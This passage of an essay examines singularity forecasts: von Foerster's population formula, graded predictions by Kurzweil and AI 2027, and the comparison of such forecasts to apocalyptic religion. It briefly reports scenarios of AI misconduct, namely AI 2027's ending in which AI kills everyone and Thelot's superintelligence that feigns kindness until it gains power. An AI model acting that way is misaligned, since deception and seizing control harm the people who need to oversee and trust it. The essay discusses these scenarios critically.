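The formula did well for three decades, and if anything its predictions were too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article in *Science* by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population in both years was higher than the formula predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose 2026 essay on the forecast is quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), writes that hyperbolic growth, the kind the formula describes, did consistently better in the 1960s and 1970s than demographers' conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low.

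Later writers disagree about when the forecast failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure from the curve to the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) to the late 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* around 2000.

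Much of the disagreement disappears once growth rates and population totals are judged separately. The growth rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula implied that it would keep rising. By 1987 the formula implied a rate of 2.5 per cent, but the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent. The population had started above the formula's curve, however, and the curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s. Anyone who graded the forecast on totals in 1987 would therefore have passed it, although the growth rate had stopped rising some twenty years earlier.

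### Why growth slowed

The mathematician Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture of population growth was correct in 1960 but stopped being correct just then. Nobody at the time could have known that the growth rate was about to peak.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the peak in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children were dying, and this effect ran out once child mortality was too low to fall much further. People also began to want fewer children, and in surveys almost everywhere they now say they want about two. Ediev still thinks the formula may have captured something real, since larger populations produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive.

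Birchenall argues that von Foerster treated a passing phase of history as a universal law, a criticism close to Popper's complaint about trends. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. He asks for the same caution about AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

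The older data also showed signs of changing trends. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve fits the whole period. Growth followed a slower curve until about 1700, when its speed roughly quadrupled, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits the data well from 1700 to 2000, but after 2000 the population is lower than that curve.

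Yakovenko then modifies the formula so that the population cannot become infinite, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. Kosmo's estimate for November 2026 is already about 8.3 billion, and the projections it reports show growth continuing into the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion. The comparison is not exact, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. But his peak looks too low, and a curve that fits three centuries of data again appears unreliable for predicting the next few years.

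The blogger Scott Alexander connects the failure to forecasts of a technological singularity. He argues that the world economy also doubled faster and faster until about 1960, and for the same reason. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which fed more people. That loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, and the singularity was, in Alexander's phrase, "cancelled". Machines did much of the work that extra people would have done, but they could not invent anything.

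Alexander adds that AI could restart the acceleration. If money can buy more AI researchers, as it once bought food for more people, growth could speed up again until something else limits it. Von Foerster's failed forecast is therefore less reassuring, because it shows only that the feedback loop between population and economic growth stopped. But Alexander calls his account very speculative. Estimates of ancient economic output are rough and rely heavily on population estimates, so the similar curves for output and population are not independent evidence.

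### "Squeezed to death"

Von Foerster and colleagues extended a population curve and described how it would end. They wrote that technology had always kept pace with population, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

One day before the end, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with about two square metres of the land area that von Foerster and colleagues used. An hour before the end, it gives 1.4 quadrillion people, each with a patch about 30 centimetres across. Nearly all the squeezing would therefore happen on the last day, when the population would have to grow twenty-threefold in 23 hours.

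Kosmo reports the demographers' objection that a human population's doubling time can't shrink without limit, because a pregnancy alone takes about nine months. The doubling time implied by the formula fell below nine months in the spring of 2025, so by then, at the latest, the formula had stopped describing growth that was possible for people. For dates after the singularity, it doesn't give a number of people at all.

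*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation, valid only while the effect of population on growth is small. That effect is large near the singularity, so the approximation fails where it predicts the singularity. Piet Hut argues that singularities in physics are likewise a reason to look for a better model, not a description of what happens next.

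The formula therefore gave useful evidence about the population of 1980 but none about how humanity would end. The prediction that people would be squeezed to death was a story added at the point where the equation broke down.

They probably knew this, since TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the trouble ahead for any population that grows ever faster. His remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep families to just over two children. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that the article originally had people "choke" to death. Von Foerster also wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article before learning that the letter was a joke.

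Others took the forecast at face value. According to SciTechDaily, a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that it showed why farmers needed pesticides. In 1971 it appeared in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court as a reason the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

### The Vienna conference

On 12 and 13 November 2026, researchers met in Vienna to mark the date. Yakovenko organised the meeting, whose programme ranged from the mathematics of singularities to religion and popular culture, according to Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*. The Economist's report, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, describes a debate about whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it.

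Participants gave examples of forecasts that led governments to act. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led them to cut pollution, and models of the pandemic led them to impose lockdowns. Such a forecast can fail because people acted on it, so a grader should not count every failure against the forecaster.

Von Foerster's forecast is a weak example of a warning that averted a disaster, though. SciTechDaily suggests that it failed because the world began to do what he recommended, and the birth rate has fallen by just over half since 1960. But the growth rate peaked within a few years of his article, and couples had their own reasons for having fewer children. A warning deserves credit for averting a disaster only if someone can trace how it changed what people did, as they can for warnings about the ozone layer.

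The report also mentions that frightening predictions about AI can backfire, because they may convince governments that AI would give them an overwhelming advantage and so strengthen the case for investing in it. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, was more worried that AI would worsen existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. He finds that societies rarely collapse from a single cause, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that extrapolates a single trend.

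### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is easier to grade than most because he made many dated predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

In 2010 Ray Kurzweil published his own assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total.

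Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same chapter. They rated fewer than half of the predictions true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter, and volunteers rated about a quarter of the predictions true or weakly true and more than half simply false.

Part of the gap comes from near misses. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" group included predictions that came true a year or two late, which a strict grader would call wrong. He also interpreted his own wording, much of which was loose. For instance, he predicted that people would typically carry at least a dozen computers on or around their bodies. Someone who counts every chip in a phone, a watch and a camera will grade this higher than someone who expects a dozen separate devices.

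The drop between the two chapters is more informative than either score. Both chapters are from the same book by the same author, and volunteers graded both, so the extra ten years probably explain much of the drop. But a low score doesn't show how a prediction failed. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would mostly use speech and gestures instead of keyboards to communicate with computers. The technology for long conversations with AI arrived a few years after that, but most people kept using keyboards.

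Kurzweil's most important prediction, human-level AI in 2029, could come true even if most of his smaller predictions failed. Many experts thought the date absurdly early when he gave it, but it no longer looks absurd.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It describes a future in which AI systems take over most programming in early 2027, then speed up AI research, and are superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and a small group of people keeps control.

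In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For quantitative predictions, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, they estimated that the world had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. At that rate, a year of progress in the story takes about eighteen months. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing an unflattering figure about their own forecast. But they chose which predictions to count and how to combine them, and they could be generous in judging whether a prediction without a number was "on schedule". An independent grader might have reached a higher or lower figure, just as Armstrong's volunteers reached a different figure from Kurzweil's when they graded his predictions.

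The larger limit is that anyone who expected AI to keep improving quickly, including people who thought superintelligence was decades away, could have predicted much of what happened in 2025. The forecast's distinctive claims are that automated research will cause an intelligence explosion in 2027 and that one of two endings will follow. A good score for 2025 adds a little support to the first claim and almost none to either ending.

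### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts about MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13 per cent of them by mid-2022, but it solved about 50 per cent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10 per cent to the results that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, including the mathematical olympiad, while experts gave them about 25 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics, where expecting little change usually works well. The same habit made their forecasts less accurate when AI was improving quickly.

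Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. Anyone who dismisses AI forecasts because Kurzweil was wrong about 2019 should also explain why cautious forecasters were wrong about 2022 and 2025.

These mistakes don't contradict Kurzweil's, because the forecasts were about different things. The benchmark forecasters underestimated what AI could do in a test. Many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, such as automated driving systems on most roads, required people to buy a technology, trust it and change their habits. One working system is enough to pass a test, but transforming the roads also takes money, laws and years of construction. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve while overestimating how quickly society will use them.

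### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists about slow changes, specifically which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the questions where expertise had not helped even in the short run.

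Long-range forecasting can work, but how well depends on the subject. Building a nuclear weapon takes known materials and years of visible preparation, whereas a border can move after a sudden revolution. The study also chose subjects that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance. In a singularity, nearly everything is supposed to change at once.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The reviewers collected the predictions and scored those whose dates had passed. Asimov did fairly well, Heinlein did badly, and Clarke was in between. Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasts, although he thought the evidence was thin.

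In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu said he thought the reviewers had been too generous, giving credit for predictions that were vague or already nearly true when they were made. Luu graded a different group of futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that most were usually wrong. He rated fewer than one in ten of Kurzweil's predictions correct. Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised *The Age of Em*, was one of the few who did well. He bets on narrow questions with agreed terms.

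Kurzweil has therefore scored 86 per cent, less than half or less than 10 per cent, depending on who graded him and which predictions they chose. No single percentage can sum up his record, so a reader needs to see the predictions and the marking rules. Luu's stricter standard is better for deciding whom to trust, because a prediction that nearly anyone would have made shows no special skill. Karnofsky was asking whether people can foresee anything useful decades ahead, and a rough success still counts for that purpose.

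### From technology to the world afterwards

These evaluations tested forecasts of population growth, device use and AI examination results, and none covered a forecast about the world after a singularity. A good record on such questions is a reason to listen to a forecaster about when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to believe their claims about who will benefit or whether people will survive. Similarly, knowing about nuclear weapons did not help Tetlock's specialists predict borders.

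The closest available evidence is how well people have predicted the effects of earlier technologies on society. Von Foerster was right that people would keep finding ways to feed themselves, but his formula did not account for how they would respond once most of their children survived. They wanted fewer children, and his population forecast failed as a result. Forecasts of free goods or universal unemployment face a similar difficulty, because they also depend on what people want and how they respond when circumstances change.

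Anyone who believes that a singularity will break every historical pattern can't treat a forecaster's record before it as proof that their description of the world afterwards is true or false. If the change is more gradual, past records matter more, and they favour shorter-term forecasts about narrower questions. The first direct tests will probably come in the 2030s, when Kurzweil's claims about the aftermath start to reach their predicted dates.

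## Which parallels do critics draw with apocalyptic religion?

Many critics already think these forecasts resemble the teachings of preachers who expected God to end the present world soon and raise the faithful to a better one. The best-known version of this comparison began as a joke in a novel.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. She is mocking the Outwarders, people who gave up their bodies to live as software. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) used the phrase as another name for the singularity. The phrase later became "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel. Doctorow and Stross (2004) say in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* that they took it from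 MacLeod.

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits him with the first use. But in the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross wrote that MacLeod said he had got it from somewhere else, though Stross could not recall where.

The joke is about clever people who expect technology to lift them into heaven and leave everyone else behind. It doesn't imply that the technology will fail, since MacLeod's Outwarders do become superhuman, and the human characters have to decide whether to live beside them or destroy them. Robin Hanson recognised himself among the targets. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a message to a mailing list of transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, Hanson (2000) wrote, "People like us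 are clearly the bad guys in the book."

Stross was less critical in 2012, when he called himself a sceptic, not a hater, and thought that uploading everyone to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool". By 2018 he no longer thought the singularity explained anything, and he wrote in *dude you broke the future* that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion".

### Four claims in one comparison

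Stross's remark is hard to assess because a forecast can look like a religion in several ways. Critics often run four claims together:

- **Structure.** The forecasts tell a story with the same parts as apocalyptic texts.
- **Descent.** The forecasters got their ideas from religious thinkers, directly or through others.
- **Function.** The beliefs do for people what religious hope does, such as easing the fear of death.
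- **Group behaviour.** Believers act like members of an apocalyptic movement, with prophets, rituals and a boundary between insiders and outsiders.

A critic can show a shared structure by comparing two texts. To show descent, they need evidence that one writer learned from another, since two people can tell the same story independently. Claims about function and group behaviour need evidence of what believers feel and do, as well as what they write.

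### Geraci's comparison of the texts

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed case that the modern belief, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI", shares a structure with ancient apocalyptic belief. His ancient examples are the Jewish works 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. Both 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch date from the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, when Jewish writers had an urgent reason to ask why good people suffer.

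In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) writes that apocalyptic religious texts share a view of the world. In this view, evil powers rule for now and make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat them and set up a perfect kingdom. The saved will live there forever in glorified, angelic bodies, because sin taints human ones. God has already planned all of this.

Geraci's main modern texts are two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. The table lists the parallels he draws and the main weakness of each.

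| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body: the mind has value and the body holds it back | A slow brain is a handicap, not a wicked enemy |
| Alienation | The righteous suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget and die. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of death (*Mind Children*, p. 121) | The ancient complaint is about injustice, but people would still forget and die in a just society |
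| An end that is near and certain | God has fixed the plan and will act soon | Computing power grows exponentially until machines overtake people (*Mind Children*, p. 68; *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, pp. 13–30) | Anyone can measure the trend, and it may stop |
| A heavenly new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and turn the universe into a thinking computer (*Robot*, p. 163; *The Singularity Is Near*, p. 21) | People and machines build it, and nothing guarantees that evil will be absent |
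| Purified bodies | Glorified bodies for the saved, including the dead | Uploaded minds with virtual bodies (*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, p. 142), and simulations of the dead (*Mind Children*, pp. 122–24) | The new bodies make nobody morally better, and a copy may not be the same person |

The first row is the weakest because Geraci has to treat two quite different oppositions, good against evil and mind against body, as versions of one idea. The last row is much stronger. Moravec and Kurzweil both write about bringing back the dead, although the falling price of computer chips gives readers no reason to expect that topic. They reason that a person is a pattern, so a sufficiently exact replica would be as good as the original. Moravec wrote that if the pattern survives, "I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." DeLashmutt, in *A better life through information technology?*, quotes this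 line and points out that Christian theologians have often relied on a similar split between soul and body to explain how a person could survive death.

Geraci chose books with prominent religious themes, and even some writers in his wider group do not fit the pattern. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted a wish for mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. He identifies the pattern in hindsight, which makes it easier to find.

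Geraci compares the West with Japan to show that different religious backgrounds can produce different expectations. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. Shinto priests held rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, although he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. On this view, machines can belong to the sacred world as it is, and people don't have to leave their bodies behind. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci asks for considerably more data.

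Geraci leaves open whether the forecasts are accurate. He wants people to notice the religious ideas because books that contain them influence public funding and policy. When the US Congress was considering a nanotechnology research programme, it invited Kurzweil to speak in favour, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the singularity.

### Where the ideas came from

The best-documented historical link between religious end-times belief and singularity forecasts is the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that the universe was evolving towards an "Omega Point", at which matter and spirit would unite in Christ. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the term for the final moment of a collapsing universe, when, he calculated, computers could process an infinite amount of information and resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Krüger (2021), in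 *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, reports that Tipler and his co-author John Barrow themselves drew the analogy with Teilhard.

Tipler identifies his Omega Point with God, but DeLashmutt argues that Tipler removed the idea's spiritual content and kept only a boundary of space and time. Tipler is also unusual in regarding the technological singularity as a small event on the way to a cosmic one. He drew on a Jesuit's work, but this does not show that Good, Vinge or Kurzweil did.

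An earlier candidate is Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who died in 1903. He taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to raise all its dead ancestors and to settle other worlds to make room for them. This closely resembles Moravec's idea of simulating the dead, but Fedorov thought the living owed their parents resurrection, whereas Moravec treated it as something that minds with plenty of computing power could do. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky knew Fedorov, so Fedorov's ideas could have reached later space enthusiasts and then transhumanists. A historian would still have to show that Moravec or Kurzweil learned from someone along that route.

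Krüger also traces singularity forecasts to the Enlightenment. French philosophers from Fontenelle to Condorcet, whose history of human progress appeared in 1795, developed the idea that knowledge must keep advancing. The historian Edward Gibbon described a progress that began very slowly and grew "by degrees with redoubled velocity". Writers had therefore put the idea behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns into words two centuries before he charted it. Krüger points out that belief in acceleration also gave people a reason to take part in progress, because they could hope to see the benefits in their own lifetimes.

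Krüger follows the scholar of religion Ernst Benz in tracing the idea of acceleration further back, to Christians, including Columbus, who thought history was speeding up as the end approached. But this line of descent passes through the Enlightenment and also leads to much of modern science and politics, so it does not single out singularity forecasts as religious. A forecaster could also have reached the idea from data on computer hardware, independently of the Christian tradition.

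Some of the smaller parallels are weak evidence that the idea of the singularity came from religion. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, whom Krüger cites, sees a similarity to the medieval theologian Anselm, who said that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him. But Kurzweil could have thought of the image without any religious influence. Kurzweil was also raised as a Unitarian, and a related church taught that everyone would be saved, as his singularity promises. Krüger warns against making too much of this, since other advocates came to the same conclusion.

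### What the belief does for people

DeLashmutt, a theologian, is more interested in what the forecasts offer their readers. He borrows the term "ultimate concern" from fellow theologian Paul Tillich, who used it for whatever a person takes completely seriously and stakes their life on. DeLashmutt thinks Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil direct this concern at information technology because they expect it to solve the problem of death.

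Their books support his argument. Moravec complains that people have "a Stone Age brain" in a world of crowded cities and unnatural work, and wants to move the mind into something more durable. Kurzweil's behaviour is further evidence. The documentary *Transcendent Man*, as Krüger describes it, shows him grieving for his father and taking 150 pills a day to try to live until the singularity.

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes presented more systematic evidence. She had collected her colleagues' predictions of when people would become immortal by uploading their minds, and nearly all expected it within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70. Fear of death is an obvious explanation, but they may also have been giving a conventional answer. Krüger also discusses Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 257 predictions about AI, in which most forecasters, expert or not, put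 its arrival 15 to 20 years away. A fifty-year-old who chose 20 years because it is a conventional answer would also be predicting immortality at 70.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who hold these beliefs, online and in person. In a 2019 essay she argued that anxiety underlies both the hope that AI will save humanity and the fear that it will end it. That would help explain why the hope and the fear occur so often in the same community, and sometimes in the same person. But her argument doesn't distinguish religious anxiety from other kinds, such as the anxiety of people who live below a cracked dam.

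### How believers behave

Transhumanists have founded organisations with leaders, meetings and a shared hope of immortality. Most describe their groups as philosophical or scientific, but Geraci considers them religious. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, which is so broad that it would include a university seminar on apes and superintelligence.

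Singler compares Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The basilisk comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. The post suggested that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. Singler treats the idea as **implicit religion**, a commitment that works like a religious one although the people who hold it would reject the label. Banning discussion of an idea about punishment after death does resemble religious behaviour. However, many members thought Roko's argument was bad, so the episode is better evidence about a few frightened readers and a moderator than about the movement as a whole.

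Other evidence weakens the comparison with religion. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought it was centuries away or would never come. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, but executives and entrepreneurs also compete for places on ordinary business courses. Admiring a founder and talking about a mission are also common in companies and political parties.

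Of the four claims, the one that these forecasts share a structure with apocalyptic religion has the most support, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil. Descent from religious belief is well documented for Tipler but doubtful for most of the others. There is some direct evidence about function, mainly from a few prominent men. The evidence about group behaviour is scattered and ambiguous.

### Hope, catastrophe and fatalism

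The books in Geraci's comparison are hopeful, but many forecasts of life after a singularity are not. In a 2008 chapter on responses to apocalyptic threats, the sociologist James Hughes distinguished hopeful, catastrophic and fatalist forms of millennialism. Christians have long disagreed along similar lines. Postmillennialists expect Christ to return after an age of perfection that people help bring about, while premillennialists expect him to return before it, following disasters that nobody can prevent.

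Kurzweil is close to the postmillennialists, because he expects steady progress to lead to a better world without a catastrophe first. *AI 2027* is closer to the premillennialists, because it describes a rapid crisis and a final struggle for control. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict catastrophe, but without the later age of perfection that gives millennialism its name.

Fatalism is the belief that people cannot change what will happen, and it can accompany either hope or dread. Kurzweil is hopeful and fairly fatalist, since he expects his growth curves to continue whatever anyone decides. Moravec's phrase "sooner or later" implies that people have even less influence. Vinge feared the singularity but was also fatalist about it, writing that if it can happen, it will. Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic of these writers about what superintelligence would do, but they are not fatalists,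 because they think people can still refuse to build it.

A newer kind of fatalism is common in the AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who still works there, replied that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed and keep building it because of pressure from competitors. His reasoning is based on incentives rather than prophecy, but anyone who accepts it may feel as helpless as a premillennialist.

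Hughes thought that millennial feeling could push slow institutions to act against real dangers, but that it could also encourage magical thinking and bias people's estimates in either direction.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, the writer Ruby Thelot (2026) applies the comparison to warnings of extinction. Thelot finds six stages in most apocalyptic stories: the world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of an upheaval, people suffer, humanity's survival is at stake, a higher power intervenes, and utopia follows. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, technologists promise a superintelligence, people lose their jobs, and the machine threatens everyone. Researchers then intervene by aligning it, and an age of abundance begins.

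Hardly any forecaster tells this whole story. Thelot takes the beginning and the end from optimists and the danger in the middle from pessimists. The stages are also so general that the history of the ozone hole fits most of them. Scientists gave a warning, the danger grew, and a treaty averted the worst. Thelot concludes that policy makers should pay less attention to the warnings, which are more interesting as "repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot thus moves from a claim about the story's structure to one about psychology, and then to a judgement about whether the danger deserves a response. That judgement needs a separate argument.

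Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a narrower complaint in a September 2026 conversation with the historian Nils Gilman. Kelly, who is religious himself, thinks there is some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". He says people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, and he finds it silly that they expect nothing in between. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects uneven improvement with new problems at every step. His complaint applies well to *AI 2027*, which offers just two endings, but less well to Amodei, who is unsure what will happen to work and government.

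Kelly also thinks a singularity is visible only in retrospect, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen. But by then Altman and Musk had already announced that it was here. Kelly could reply that they can't know that yet.

Gilman draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused modern political movements such as Marxism and fascism of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final state of history by human effort. Gilman extends the charge to Silicon Valley's optimists and pessimists alike, and describes a small caste that believes it is overseeing the last judgement. That description fits an executive who is building superintelligence and says that it may save or destroy the world, but it is a poor description of people who want nobody to build it, since they are trying to prevent the final event.

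Some speakers now use the Bible to interpret AI rather than to criticise forecasters. The investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained recordings, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel has large investments in technology companies that such people might restrict. Thelot instead identifies the Antichrist with a superintelligence that pretends to be kind until it has enough power. Both draw on the tradition of a deceiver who wins the world's trust, but that tradition doesn't identify the deceiver.

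In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished, he compared the present with the Tower of Babel, which its builders in Genesis wanted to reach the heavens. He warned against "building a future that excludes God" and treats other people as a means, and called this an old temptation in technical form. The Babel story is about pride and power rather than the end times. The pope's warning would apply to people who build AI to dominate others even if no singularity ever came, so it differs from the charge that forecasters have reinvented the apocalypse.

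### What is missing from the likeness

Defenders of the forecasts object that the comparison overlooks differences, first of all that the forecasts don't depend on God. In principles published in 1999, Yudkowsky insisted that the singularity was sharply distinct from religion. Krüger notes that the young Yudkowsky also wrote that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". His denial doesn't settle what role the belief played in his life, but his forecast did not require supernatural help. DeLashmutt accepts this difference but considers it a fault in the forecasts. He argues that Christians place their hope in a God who controls history, whereas Moravec's hope depends on human technology.

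Singularity forecasts can treat the future as predetermined without invoking God, with evolution or physics partly taking the place of God's plan in Revelation. Krüger includes inevitability among the standard elements of the singularity as Vinge and Kurzweil describe it, and Geraci cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics.

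Forecasters also leave out the judgement of the dead, according to Krüger. In Jewish and Christian tradition, salvation depends on how God judges a person's conduct, but the forecasts he studied offer immortality to every living person, good or bad. Thelot expects the benefits to go to those who can afford them, though this is a prediction of what would happen rather than a description of what forecasters promise. Even if Thelot is right, people would be excluded because they were poor, not because they had been found guilty.

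The third difference is that people's choices can change the outcome. This is true of Amodei's forecast, of *AI 2027*, which has two endings, and above all of that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote their book to persuade people to stop building superhuman AI. It is much less true of Moravec's. Some religious prophecies also leave room for choice. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. A warning that people can act on is closer to Jonah's prophecy than to Revelation's, in which the end is already fixed.

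Amodei tries to keep this third difference clear by warning against talking like a prophet. A prophet who leads people to salvation already knows where they are going, while Amodei wants readers to treat the good outcome as a practical goal they could fail to reach. Gilman still lists him among the industry's prophets. Forecasters who choose plainer words also have little control over how audiences interpret them. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told Tim Higgins of the *Wall Street Journal* that his congregation is more anxious about AI than about wars or the economy. The more predictions of doom they hear, he said, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

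## Does resemblance to religion count against the forecast?

Resemblance to religious end-times belief doesn't by itself show whether a forecast about AI is right, because two similar stories can both be true, both be false, or be one of each. Joseph Hutchinson's congregation in South Carolina hears warnings about AI and concludes that the preacher was right, while many critics conclude from the same likeness that the forecasters are wrong. Both groups need a further reason. Critics have offered several, some much better than others.

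### Where an idea comes from

The simplest argument against the forecast commits the **genetic fallacy**, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. The argument is that the singularity is false because it sounds like religion or came from it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported radiation left over from a hot early universe, and most of the doubters dropped their objections.

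Charles Stross came close to this kind of argument in 2011, when he traced transhumanism back to Nikolai Fedorov, the librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. jfm (2011), in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, shared the post on LessWrong and wondered whether it was more than guilt by association. One reader asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. The same reader gave a mock proof that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is antisemitic, because the Enlightenment can be traced back to Martin Luther, who hated Jews. Another reader replied that Fedorov's beliefs matter only if modern transhumanists share his mistakes.

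Some forecasts may share a mistake with the religious beliefs they resemble. If the information needed to reconstruct people who died long ago no longer exists, Fedorov and Moravec were both wrong to think that anyone could bring them back. But that objection is about lost information, and it would be just as strong if Moravec had thought of the idea first.

### A wish as the cause of a belief

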